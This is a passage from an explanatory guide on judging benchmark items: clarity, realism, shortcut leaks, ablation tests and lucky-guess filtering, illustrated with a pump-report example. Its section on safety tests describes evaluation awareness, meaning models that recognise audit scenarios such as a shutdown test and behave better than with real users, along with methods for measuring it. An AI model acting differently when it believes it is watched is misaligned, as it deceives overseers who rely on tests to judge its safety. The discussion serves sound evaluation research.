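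A task can state arbitrary details without giving away the solution. Printing the four required strings in the archive task would not have helped an agent work out how to archive a folder. The alternative, a grader that accepts any sensible key names, is harder to write.

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle tried to measure how much scores would rise if questions were clearer. They prompted an existing model to flag underspecified questions in four datasets. It flagged 15.9% of the questions sampled from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and 53.4% of those in FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. These shares are rough, because the model was right only 71% to 77% of the time on labelled questions. It also wasn't shown any accompanying passages, which might have clarified some of the questions.

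Other models then rewrote the flagged questions. On the rewritten questions from HotpotQA, another dataset of questions that require combining facts, GPT-4o's word-overlap score against the reference answers rose from 34.6% to 51.8%. Most scores on the other datasets also rose, although Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on TriviaQA fell slightly.

The rewriting models had seen the reference answers, so part of the improvement could come from hints in the new questions. The researchers found little overlap in wording between the new questions and the answers, so direct copying is unlikely. But a question can hint at the answer without sharing any words with it. For example, adding "the Italian-born physicist" to a question about a scientist rules out most candidates without naming anyone. The researchers acknowledge that some rewritten questions may have become too easy and treat the improvement as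 an upper bound.

Making a question clearer can also make the task less realistic. Li and colleagues rewrote open-ended questions from the internet so that each had one fixed answer, and they concede that this left "some unnatural details" in the tasks.

### When the request is vague on purpose

More than half of natural queries are ambiguous, according to a finding from the AmbigQA dataset cited in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). A good assistant sometimes has to ask what the user means, but *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models rarely do so even when they recognize the ambiguity. *APEX-Accounting* removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to decline or ask for clarification, and it lists as a limitation that the benchmark doesn't test this skill.

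A benchmark that tests whether agents ask for clarification needs unclear requests, but its makers still have to know exactly what each request is missing. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from complete tasks, removes one or two pieces of information, and runs several attempts at each shortened task. If every attempt fails, the missing information was probably essential. If every attempt succeeds in the same way, agents could infer it.

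Removing information from a request sometimes turns it into a different task that is still clear. Cutting "between the age of 18-34" from a request for a list of users leaves a clear request for all users, so an agent has no reason to ask anything. Pu and colleagues use a model to find such cases, and excluded 18 of 233 candidates from one set of office tasks this way. During the test, a simulated user answers questions about the removed information and tells the agent to use its judgement on everything else.

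Scoring needs a different rule as well. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, made six unclear versions of each of 48 tasks, with the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. An agent that stops to ask a sensible question leaves the task unfinished, so an ordinary grader would fail it. They estimated what each run would have achieved if the user had replied:

J_clar = (1 − C) × J + C × F

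where J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, C is 1 if the agent asked for clarification and 0 otherwise, and F is the same system's average success on the complete version of the task. The estimate is optimistic, since it assumes that the user's reply supplies everything that was missing.

AM-Bench also grades agents on constraints that the request leaves out. In the versions with unclear constraints, agents finished almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell by 73 percentage points. Such grading would be a fault in an ordinary benchmark, but here it measures how much harm an incomplete request can do. It would be unfair to read the drop as disobedience.

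A third option is to accept several answers. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) tests models on vague financial questions. It computes a reference answer for each reading of a question and also scores whether the response states which basis it used.

### Two pumps fail in June

Suppose that a second pump at the cooling plant also failed in June, and the collection contains these two reports:

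- Report 16, 20 May: "Pump 4 motor drawing too much current. Winding will burn out if we keep running it."
- Report 21, 26 June: "Pump 4 stopped at 14:10. Motor winding burnt out."

The question is still "What caused the June pump failure, and which earlier report warned of it?", and the reference answer is still the blocked grease line and Report 13. Both original quotations are real and support that answer. A search for "grease" and "bearing" would miss both Pump 4 reports.

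An independent solver answers that the motor winding burnt out and that Report 16 warned of it. The reports support both parts of this answer, and nothing in the question excludes Pump 4. The reference answer is also correct, but for Pump 2, so the fault is in the question's wording.

The best revision is probably "What caused Pump 2 to fail in June, and which earlier report warned of it?" The manager would know the pump number, and the report headers do not contain it, so a model still has to read the reports. "The pump failure of 11 June" is just as clear, but it would let a model find Report 19 from its header. Asking about both failures would also work, but the item would need more evidence, a longer reference answer and a new grader.

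A new solver should try the revised question, because the first solver now knows about both pumps. If the dataset is meant to test clarification, the original question can stay, but the grader must be changed to pass a response that either asks which pump the user means or correctly explains both failures and names both warnings.

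## Would anyone really need to do this task?

A question can have a single defensible answer, supported by real evidence, and still ask for something nobody wants to know. A model that answers it correctly has shown some ability, but this is weak evidence that the model would be useful to anyone.

Benchmark papers use "realistic" in three senses. The *request* is realistic if people actually make requests like it. The *materials* are realistic if the files, tools and software look and behave like real ones. The *mix* is realistic if each kind of task makes up about the same share of the dataset as it does of real work or use. A reviewer can judge the request and the materials from a single item, but has to look at the whole dataset to judge the mix.

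An item can be realistic in one sense and artificial in another. For *ChatBench* (2025), paid participants talked to a chatbot in their own words, so the conversations were real, but the researchers had told them which exam question to answer. People who want the answer for themselves may behave differently, as *ChatBench* acknowledges. In other items, the request is realistic but the source material is not. People often ask for help with travel expense claims, but the item may include a one-page expense policy that lacks the exceptions and contradictions of a real one.

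*RealCompanion* (2026) compares benchmarks that use records of a particular person, and it classifies the records separately from the questions. It counts a record as real only if people produced it while using a deployed system for their own purposes, which excludes records from recruited participants, models or public activity. A separate column shows whether a person wrote the questions, a model generated them, or the benchmark took them unchanged from the record. When a benchmark pairs a real record with generated questions, someone still has to check whether the questions are realistic.

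### Tasks taken from practice

The most direct way to get realistic requests is to collect ones that people have already made. Many coding benchmarks take tasks from public code repositories. WildBench contains 1,024 tasks selected from over a million conversations between people and chatbots, according to *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026).

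In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from conference papers published up to 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used at least some constructed tasks, such as questions about a fictional conversation. The review predates most current agent benchmarks, so these shares may have changed.

Logs of real use are also biased, because they contain only what people already ask for. Users take time to discover what a new model can do, and some never think of asking for help with certain tasks. *LifeVal* therefore started from surveys of how people spend their time, then asked 3,837 Americans how much they would have paid in 2025 for a perfect digital assistant's help with various activities. Hours alone would have been a poor guide, since people spend a lot of time sleeping but an assistant can't do it for them, while a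 tax return takes little time but matters a great deal. The survey produced a ranking of 148 kinds of activity, but the answers are guesses about an imaginary product and come from a single country.

Other benchmarks start from a description of a job. *SaaS-Bench*, for example, generates tasks from professional roles and typical workflows. This makes a task relevant to the job but not necessarily representative of it. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) found that many automatically generated benchmarks contain only simplified fragments of real work. Tasks written by people often draw on more fields and skills.

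People who do a task themselves can notice such simplifications. *LifeVal* accepts only writers who have completed their task several times and have lived with the results for over a year. The tasks use the writers' own ChatGPT conversations, with personal details removed or replaced. Each task then goes through at least three rounds of human review:

1. Another task writer, with knowledge of the subject if necessary, checks accuracy, realism and completeness.
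2. A trained lead reviewer checks that the task is hard enough and that a solver could complete it with the information provided.
3. A third expert reads the completed task and signs it off.

Realism is an explicit criterion only in the first round, so it depends mostly on the writer and one peer. These two people can probably catch a step that no real user would take, but they cannot tell from their own experience how common a task is.

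### The mix of tasks

Wang and colleagues compared the mix of tasks in 43 agent benchmarks, 72,342 tasks in total, with employment in the United States. They used a model to match a sample of the tasks to occupations and activities in a government database. Two human annotators checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

Most of the tasks belonged to computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of American jobs. Management made up 1.4% of the tasks and legal work 0.3%, although the researchers classed 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks as digital. They suspect that benchmark builders choose fields where tasks are easy to specify and answers easy to check.

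Each coding task in such a collection may be perfectly realistic. The mix only matters when someone treats the average score as an estimate of performance across all work. Let b_k be the share of items from field k and s_k the model's success rate on them. The benchmark score is

score = Σ b_k × s_k

Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of coding tasks and 40% of legal tasks. A benchmark with 80% coding tasks and 20% legal tasks gives it a score of 80%, and one with those shares reversed gives it 50%. If a dataset labels each item with its field, anyone can replace each b_k with that field's share of real work and recalculate the score. This works only if every field has enough items for a reliable success rate, and a field with no items cannot be included.

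### What realism ratings measure

When a model has generated a dataset's items, builders often ask people to rate how natural the items seem. Feng, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Reconstructing the Right Episode* (2026) for SCALE-QA, a benchmark of 3,000 multiple-choice questions about long conversations. In one item, a user mentions that new projects must run on a single consumer graphics card or processor. Much later, the user asks which language model to choose, and only the smallest option meets this requirement.

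Three annotators each rated the same 300 items from 1 to 5. They did not see the reference answers, the intended evidence or any model's responses. The average ratings were 3.80 for naturalness, 4.91 for answerability, 3.99 for the plausibility of the constraints and 1.45 for the risk of ambiguity, where lower is better. The annotators also answered the questions, and their majority answer matched the reference answer on 296 of the 299 items that had a majority.

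The answerability rating is convincing because the annotators showed that they could answer, but the naturalness rating is harder to interpret. The three annotators' average naturalness ratings were 4.17, 4.04 and 3.20, so replacing one person could noticeably change the result. The gap between the highest and lowest of these averages is about twice the gap between the most and least natural of the ten subject areas. The sample also contained no genuine requests, so nobody knows how the same annotators would have rated them.

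The annotators read short dialogues, typically seven turns long. In the main test, models received the same dialogues mixed with unrelated conversations, in threads of about 128,000 tokens (word fragments). The ratings therefore assess the request and its immediate context, but not whether the whole thread resembles one a real user would produce. Ratings like these can expose stilted wording or an absurd rule, but they can't establish whether anyone makes such requests, or how often.

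A rating can also combine realism with fluency, which is easier to achieve. *DocHop-QA* (Park, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,379 generated questions about biomedical articles. Most of the questions require combining two documents. The paper's "Reality/Fluency" scale gives 4 points to a realistic and coherent question and 3 to one that is slightly awkward but interpretable. Fifteen people rated 50 questions, and three models rated the same ones. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, then rated the whole dataset and gave about 92% of the questions at least 3 points.

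Agreement between people and models looks excellent or poor depending on the statistic. The table shows Gwet's AC2, which stays high when nearly all ratings are alike, and Spearman's ρ, which measures how similarly two raters rank the questions.

| Model | AC2 | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.874 | −0.163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.911 | 0.445 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.935 | 0.099 |

Park and colleagues attribute the low correlations to a ceiling effect, since most questions received high ratings, and consider AC2 the more suitable measure. Suppose a person gives 49 of 50 questions a 4 and one a 3, and a model does the same but gives the 3 to a different question. They agree on 96% of the questions, yet the correlation is just below zero. The AC2 values show that people and models both found most of the questions acceptable, but they don't show that Qwen3.5-9B can pick out the unrealistic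 ones, which a reviewer would need it to do.

The scale is also lenient. One example in the models' instructions is a disease-prevention question that compares the role of DNMTs, enzymes that modify DNA, in lung cancer with health disparities among Arab Americans. It receives 3 points because a reader can interpret it as a comparative research question, though it is hard to imagine a researcher wanting to compare the two.

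None of the fifteen raters had a background in biomedicine. In a later check, three experts with doctorates, two of them in medical fields, judged 84% of 50 questions answerable. That doesn't mean they would ask those questions themselves, so it might be better to ask experts when they last needed to know something similar.

### Safety tests that look like tests

In a safety test, an unrealistic task may change the behavior the test is meant to measure. A model that recognizes a test could behave better than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*.

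The problem is common in automated audits, where one model plays the user, invents the files and tool outputs, and steers the model under test into a situation where it might misbehave. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to an open-source auditing tool, added measures to make the scenarios more realistic.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in two main ways. They can count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test, which gives a lower bound because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. They can also ask a model to tell test transcripts from real ones. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) consider this closer to an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise.

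*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses the second approach. A judge model compares one audit transcript with one real transcript and picks the more realistic one. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick the audit about half the time.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started each audit partway through a real coding session, so the auditor only had to continue it. They gave the auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions to a model), tool definitions and code. Ahlqvist and colleagues instead had the auditor draft several versions of each turn and keep the one that the tested model judged most like real use.

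| Study | Audits | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Debugging tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% | 32.8% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Various scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues | Various scenarios, GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Lim and Neo | Coding sessions, three models | 29% | 42% |

The studies used different judges and different real transcripts, so the rates are comparable only within a row. For Lim and Neo, "before" means audits the auditor built from scratch. The real sessions that their audits continued scored 43% against other real sessions, so the continuations looked almost exactly as real as their sources, though this comparison used only ten source sessions. In their 900 audits, no model stated that it was in a test, and five expressed some suspicion.

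Realistic materials do not help much if the scenario itself is suspicious. Kissane and colleagues also tested a scenario in which a model learns that it is about to be shut down. With real prompts and tools, the win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts and tools to the new version raised it only to 19.3%. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests that models' awareness of being tested may be partly unavoidable, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do. In Kissane and colleagues' study, the judge tended to mistake even real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests.

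One realistic part isn't enough to make a whole task realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* reports that a prompt generator made the first message of an audit more realistic, but not the transcript as a whole.

The win rate also depends on how the judge sees the transcripts. Menon found in *Measuring eval awareness* that judges favored whichever transcript came second. Moving the audit from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Claude Opus 4.5. Averaging over both orders removes this bias. But when the same judges scored transcripts one at a time, every audit scored below every real transcript, which implies a win rate of 0%. The experiment used only ten audits and ten real transcripts, but the order effect is large enough that a win rate from a single order is hard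 to trust.

More realism can also move an audit away from its purpose. In the study by Ahlqvist and colleagues, audits followed their original instructions less closely as they became more realistic, especially for GPT-5.5. Reviewers of ordinary items face the same risk, so after rewriting a task to sound natural, they should check that it still tests what it was written to test.

The mix also matters for forecasting how often a model will misbehave after release. OpenAI made these forecasts by having models continue conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. For 95% of the forecasts, the actual rate was within a factor of about 11 of the prediction, which is close enough to separate rare failures from common ones. If the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000 turns, the actual number could plausibly be between 1 and 110.

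An audit can also miss a problem because no scenario covers it. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. That failure doesn't show that the models had recognized that they were being tested. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviors involved.

### The case for artificial tasks

Realistic tasks usually need several abilities at once, so a failure is hard to explain. If a task has five independent steps and a model succeeds at each with a probability of 0.9, it completes the whole task with a probability of

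0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

A score of 59% doesn't show whether the model is slightly unreliable at everything or bad at one step, but an artificial task can test one step alone. Bean and colleagues recommend controlling for abilities that a benchmark doesn't intend to measure. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a specific output format, which can be difficult for a model.

Artificial details can also prevent a model from relying on what it already knows. SCALE-QA uses fictional organizations and unusual rules so that a model has to find the rule in the conversation. With real company policies, a correct answer could come from training data. The invented rules may lower the naturalness ratings, but they make the benchmark a better test of memory for the conversation.

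Success on artificial tasks that test individual steps does not guarantee success on a whole task. A model could find every relevant file and do every calculation correctly when asked to, but fail to notice that a task requires both. *SQBench* (2026) therefore supplements its level of basic diagnostic tasks with general workflows and tasks from specific fields. It reports a profile for each level and does not claim to simulate an occupation.

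### When to require realism

Whether to reject an unrealistic item depends on what the dataset's builders want to conclude from the scores. If they want to estimate how useful a model would be in a job, every request should be one that somebody in that job would make, and the materials should contain the usual gaps and clutter, because handling them is part of the job. The builders should also publish the intended mix of tasks, or label the items so that others can reweight them.

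For a safety test, the scenario and materials should be as plausible as possible. Builders should not reject a scenario only because it is rare. They should report how easily models recognize that they are being tested, and treat good behavior in an obvious test as weak evidence of safety.

If the dataset measures a single ability, its items do not need to be realistic to be accepted. The builders should instead state which ability each item isolates and report these items separately. Unrealistic items that do not isolate an ability are better left out.

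### Counting a word in 40 reports

Suppose a generator proposes this question for the pump collection: "How many reports contain the word 'bearing'?" Five of the 40 reports contain it:

- Report 13 warns about the bearing in Pump 2.
- Report 19 records its failure in June.
- Report 20 describes the replacement.
- Report 27 notes that a bearing in Pump 5 is running normally.
- Report 34 states that Pump 1 stopped in October because a bearing seized.

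The reference answer, five, is correct, and a script can confirm it. The question is clear, the headers do not contain the answer, and the materials are as realistic as for any other question about the collection. But the request is unrealistic. A maintenance manager has little use for the count, because three of the five reports concern the same bearing and one reports no problem. Anyone who did need it, such as an editor standardizing the vocabulary, would use a search function.

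Adding a story, such as "My boss wants to know how many reports contain the word 'bearing'", makes the wording more natural but doesn't explain why anyone would want the number. The reviewer should ask what the boss might want to find out. For example, the boss might need to decide which pumps to inspect more closely, which suggests the question "Which pumps stopped this year because a bearing failed?"

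The new reference answer is Pump 2 and Pump 1, with Reports 19 and 34 as evidence. The reviewer has to reread all 40 reports before accepting it, because a report might describe a seized bearing without using the word "seized". A maintenance planner should also confirm that the question is worth asking.

The original question could stay in a dataset that tests whether a model can search every file without missing one. It suits that purpose well because the answer is a single number, which will be wrong if the model overlooks one report. The builders should then label the question as a search exercise and keep its score separate from the results on maintenance questions.

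## Can the item be answered by a shortcut?

A question that a manager would ask can still be trivial, meaning that a model can answer it without using the ability the dataset measures. For example, a model can answer "Who wrote Report 19?" without reading the report. An easy item still requires that ability, even though nearly every model gets it right. "What happened to Pump 2's bearing on 11 June?" is easy because Report 19 gives the answer in a few words, but a model still has to find the report and read it.

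Scores alone can't separate trivial items from items that require reading the source, since strong models may get both right every time. Models can even score low on a trivial item. If a question asks for an obscure fact that only a few models remember from training, most models will fail it, and those that succeed will have answered without reading the source. Reviewers therefore have to consider how a model could reach the answer.

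### Five shortcuts

The pump collection could contain any of these:

- *Prior knowledge.* "What happens to a bearing when its grease line is blocked?" needs none of the 40 reports.
- *Cues in the answer options.* If the alternatives to "a blocked grease line" are "lightning", "sabotage" and "a software update", nobody has to open a report.
- *A single passage in a multi-step item.* The question is supposed to require two reports, but one of them gives away both parts of the answer.
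- *Leaked field names.* If the reports were in a database, a column called "stopped_by_blocked_grease_line" would reveal the cause before a model had read a single row.
- *Trivial metadata lookup.* The answer is a label such as a title, date, author or file name.

A script can find some of these leaks. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark of agents with unreliable tools, searches for the reference answer in the prompt, tool descriptions and metadata, error messages, and recovery hints. Human reviewers then look for less literal leaks. The usual test for the other shortcuts is to remove part of the item and see whether models can still answer it.

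### Removing parts of the item

Researchers call this an ablation test. Each version targets a different shortcut.

| Test | What the model receives | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Question only (closed-book) | The question and any answer options | Prior knowledge, or a cue in the wording or options |
| Options only | The answer options without the question | A cue in the options |
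| Metadata only | The question with titles, dates, authors and file names | Metadata lookup |
| One passage removed | The question and all the material except one passage | The passage is unnecessary |

The last row is the leave-one-out test that Chen and colleagues used to check evidence.

Such tests predate today's models. In 2018, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues examined in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* whether the way people write a dataset leaves cues to the answers. One dataset with this problem is SNLI, in which a model has to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, Shao (2026) found that a small model given only the second sentence still chose the right label 59.75% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing.

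Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested MMCR, a set of 276 multiple-choice questions about scientific papers, by giving two language models the questions and options without the papers. They flagged the questions that the models got right. Before discarding a flagged question, they read the models' reasoning to check that the answer wasn't a lucky guess. The two models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably recognize more of the papers.

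PoVisLE, a set of 2,366 questions about images from Polish culture, went through two such tests during its construction. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, first gave 11 models the image and the answer options but no question. If the models succeeded more than about 60% of the time, annotators revised the item, for example by writing more plausible wrong options or making the question open-ended. The second test left out the image, and annotators rewrote or removed any question that models could still answer.

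The researchers repeated both ablations on the finished test set. Without the question, the strongest models got no open-ended items right and did little better than chance on yes/no items, but they still got 39.5% to 56.0% of the multiple-choice items right. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 61.3% on the multiple-choice items with the question and 53.0% without it. Random guessing would have scored 0.38%, because an answer counted only if the model chose it in every rotation of the options.

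Kołos and colleagues suggest that the right option may simply fit the image better than the others. A model may still need to recognize a Polish building or custom to pick it, so the item has some value, but a correct answer is weak evidence that the model understood the question. The multiple-choice scores therefore warrant more caution than the benchmark's overall result, which falls by about half when the question is missing.

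Removing material is more informative if the test removes exactly what the question is about. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, adapted the test to each kind of question about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files:

- For a question about text, a model receives the full document without the source passage.
- For a question about a table, it receives the document without that table, and separately without any tables.
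- For a question about an image, it receives only the text.

They discard the question if the model still answers correctly. For the pump item, the model would receive the 39 reports other than Report 19. If a second report also gave the cause of the failure, this test would reveal it, but a closed-book test would not.

Shao proposes swapping the evidence instead of removing it. Each question keeps its reference answer but receives the evidence from another item. The difference in accuracy shows how much the evidence matters:

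ΔEvi = Acc_full − Acc_shuffled

On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, accuracy fell by 63 to 68 percentage points for four small neural models, so the evidence mattered. On SNLI, stronger models lost 26 to 37 points, but a simple word-based model lost nothing because it was too weak to use the first sentence. A drop near zero therefore needs a second test with a better model before it can be taken to show that the evidence is irrelevant.

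A model's score without the evidence also needs to be compared with the right baseline. In one dataset that Shao rebuilt, a model scored 97.5% from the questions alone, but 578 of the 600 items had the same label, so always choosing that label would have scored 96.3%.

### Reading the label

Metadata lookup needs particular attention when a model writes the items. Generators often receive titles, dates and authors along with the text, and questions about these fields are easy to write because the answers are short, unambiguous and easy to verify. A prompt that asks for clear questions with short factual answers may therefore lead the generator to write questions about metadata. Yang and colleagues had to forbid questions about file names for this reason.

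Shaik and colleagues had a similar problem. Their generator received a list of facts about each Word file's formatting, properties and structure, and wrote far too many questions about fonts. They limited these to two or three per document and told the generator to prioritize other features, such as comments and equations. This shows how strongly the input can shape the questions, though it doesn't prove that a generator given a list of authors will ask about authors.

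Dataset builders can control the source material before they generate questions. In *LitTraceQA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built questions that require a system to find the right scientific papers, locate the evidence and give an answer. They chose candidates by title and abstract from 27,487 paper records, but used a paper only if they had its text. They then gave the generator that text and a type of evidence to ask about, such as a table, figure or equation. This makes a question less likely to depend only on a title.

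Three "challenger" models then tried to answer each question without the papers, and the researchers removed the questions that the models could answer reliably. Of the 4,978 questions that remained, all three models had failed on 61.9% and exactly one had succeeded on 38.1%. For example, one question was how much a robot-control method improved success rates, and over how many real-world tasks. The paper reports 28% over 12 tasks. The challengers gave plausible but wrong answers, ranging from 11 to 25 for the improvement and from 4 to 18 for the number of tasks.

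The systems that LitTraceQA is meant to test also receive a pool of metadata, including abstracts, that the challengers did not have. One published example asks for the main results of three papers. Each challenger filled in only one of six table cells correctly, so the question passed as hard. But all the evidence comes from the three abstracts, so a system with the pool could probably answer without opening a paper. A metadata-only test with the same pool would have caught this. A human reviewer might have too, but Liu and colleagues list human quality control as future work.

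The same gap appears with a much simpler item. Suppose a generator proposes "Who wrote Report 12?" for the pump collection, with the reference answer "Lena Brandt". The name is in the report's header, the question has only one answer, and a manager might well ask it in order to contact the author. In a closed-book test, every model fails because it can't know the name without the files. A reviewer who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the item requires reading the reports, when the header is enough.

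In the metadata-only test, a model sees the 40 headers without the text below them. It finds Report 12, reads the name and answers correctly every time, so the item is trivial.

However, a script that rejected every item whose answer appears in a header would reject some good items. "Who first warned that Pump 2's bearing would seize?" also has a name as its answer, but a model has to read the reports to know that the warning is in Report 13. If five people each wrote eight of the 40 reports, a model that saw only the headers would guess the right name about 20% of the time, so one correct answer wouldn't show that the item was trivial. The reviewer could ask for the report number as well, which would make a lucky guess much less likely.

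The original question about Report 12 is legitimate if the dataset tests whether a system can read document properties. Shaik and colleagues include 17 questions about authors, titles and creation dates among their 383 Word items because they want to know whether AI products can read Office files properly. They exclude properties that few users would care about, such as internal identifiers.

GPT-5.5 Thinking, in its web interface, got only 6% of the Word metadata lookups right. In this benchmark, that result reveals a weakness in how the product handles files, but it would be misleading in a benchmark of reasoning about documents.

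Using metadata can also be one step in a larger task. "Which reports from April describe a problem that later stopped a pump?" requires the dates in the headers, but the dates alone don't answer it. A reviewer should reject such an item only if the metadata is enough on its own.

### A blind vote and a search for other evidence

*Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a closed-book test with a check of the evidence. Its benchmark has 2,400 questions about a year of simulated group chats at a company. Each of the five projects contains over 10,000 messages.

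In the first phase, four models receive the question and any answer options, without the chats. Each returns an answer, a confidence score and its reasoning. The researchers sort the results into four scenarios:

| Scenario | Models' answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A: serious leakage | Most are right, with high confidence | Reject |
| B: random guessing | Scattered, with low confidence | Keep |
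| C: strong distractors | Most are wrong | Keep and mark as high quality |
| D: premium difficulty | Only one or two are right, with sophisticated reasoning | Keep |

Only scenario A leads to automatic rejection. This avoids rejecting items over a few lucky guesses, but the labels for C and D seem too generous. If a model reasons its way to the right answer without the chats, it may have found a shortcut that the other models missed. And if most models agree on a "wrong" answer, the reference answer could itself be wrong, at least in a dataset about facts that models can learn.

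The second phase divides the chats into segments that correspond to the employees' tasks. In the *sufficiency test*, a model receives only the segment that contains the evidence. It must answer correctly and cite the speaker, time and content of the messages it relied on. If it can't, the researchers reject the item.

The *uniqueness test* checks every other segment in two steps:

1. The model has to choose one of the answer options. If it chooses wrongly, the segment passes.
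2. If it chooses correctly, it tries again with "cannot determine" as an additional option and has to explain its reasoning. If it still gives the reference answer, the item goes to a human reviewer.

The first step is quick, but a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Each project has more than 400 tasks, so if every task has its own segment, guessing alone would send about 100 segments per question to the second step. In that step, a model that had only guessed can report that the segment doesn't contain the answer. A human reviewer then decides whether a flagged segment supports the answer.

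In the third phase, people audit the items, prioritizing those flagged in the second phase and spot-checking the rest. They check whether the question is natural, the answer rigorous, the wrong options plausible and the evidence sufficient. Items that fail are rejected, or revised and sent through all the phases again.

As a final check, Hu and colleagues gave the finished questions to GPT-4.1-mini without the chats. They report scores at or below chance, which they put at 25%. Scores on the questions about applying remembered rules were far below chance, between 7.8% and 11.7%. These results suggest that the model couldn't answer from prior knowledge, but they also show that the options aren't neutral. The researchers had deliberately added wrong options that fit common sense but break a rule from the chats. A model that learned to avoid the most sensible-looking option could rule out one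 of the four and raise its chance of guessing correctly to a third.

The 25% baseline also doesn't suit the benchmark's recall questions, which are open-ended. GPT-4.1-mini got 15.0% of the single-fact questions right. Some recall questions only ask whether an event happened, so a few lucky guesses are expected, but the other questions it got right would be worth reading.

### Lucky guesses

A majority vote can reject sound items by accident. Suppose five models each guess independently among four options, and a reviewer rejects the item if at least three are right. The probability of rejection is

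P(X ≥ 3) = 10 × (1/4)³ × (3/4)² + 5 × (1/4)⁴ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁵ ≈ 0.104

where X is the number of correct guesses. The rule would therefore reject about 104 of 1,000 sound items. With four models, as in the vote by Hu and colleagues, at least three guess correctly only 5.1% of the time, and their requirement of high confidence should lower this further.

Smaller panels can be much more vulnerable to lucky guesses. With two models and five options, as in MMCR, random guessing makes both models correct 4% of the time and at least one correct 36% of the time. If one correct answer is enough to flag an item, it is essential to read the models' reasoning before discarding the item.

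Luck could also explain much of the 38.1% of LitTraceQA questions that one challenger answered correctly. With four options, three independent guessers are as likely to produce exactly one correct answer as none. About half of the multiple-choice questions that survived the filter would then have one correct answer by chance. Multiple-choice questions make up 60.8% of the set, so guessing would account for about 30 of the 38.1 percentage points, even if no model guessed a table correctly.

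All these calculations assume that the models guess independently, which is unlikely because they learned from similar text and so tend to favor the same option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one collection of results, compared with 33% for random choices. The overlap was greater among more accurate models and those from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

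Some models also prefer certain answer letters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found this pattern across 24 models by rotating the options, though the pattern depended largely on one very small model. These studies gave the models complete questions, so they measured shared errors, not blind guesses. Models have less to go on when the source is missing, and their shared habits may make their guesses just as similar.

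If all five models always made the same guess, they would all be right 25% of the time, and the majority rule would reject 250 of 1,000 sound items, compared with 104 if they guessed independently. If they guessed alike on half of the items and independently on the rest, it would reject about 177. Adding more models of the same kind would help less than the formula suggests.

Rotating the answer options helps detect a model's preference for a particular letter. A model that always chooses B will be right in only one of four rotations, so a reviewer who requires a correct answer in every rotation won't mistake this habit for knowledge. But a model that chooses an option because it sounds sensible will usually choose it in every position. The options may contain a cue, or the sensible option may just happen to be correct.

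Rejecting every item of the second kind would leave a dataset in which the sensible-looking option is usually wrong, which is itself a cue. It is better for a reviewer to read each item first. If the models' reasoning relies on a known fact or an implausible set of alternatives, the reviewer can repair the question or replace the options. If the reasoning is only a reasonable guess, the item can stay.

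## Does keeping the items that models fail also keep the flawed ones?

Closed-book tests remove items that models can answer without the source. Many dataset builders also apply a *difficulty screen*, which gives chosen models the complete item, including the source, and keeps the item only if they fail. They do this because a test that every model passes can't be used to rank the models. *Humanity's Last Exam*, for example, rejected any question that a leading model answered correctly, according to the University of Sydney (2026).

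A model can fail an item because the item is hard or because the reference answer is wrong, and a difficulty screen records only the failure. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives an example from SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. Jake brings six balloons to a park and buys three more there. The question asks how many balloons he brought to the park, and the reference answer is 9. A model that correctly answers 6 fails, so a difficulty screen would keep this easy question as a hard one.

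### The error rate among survivors

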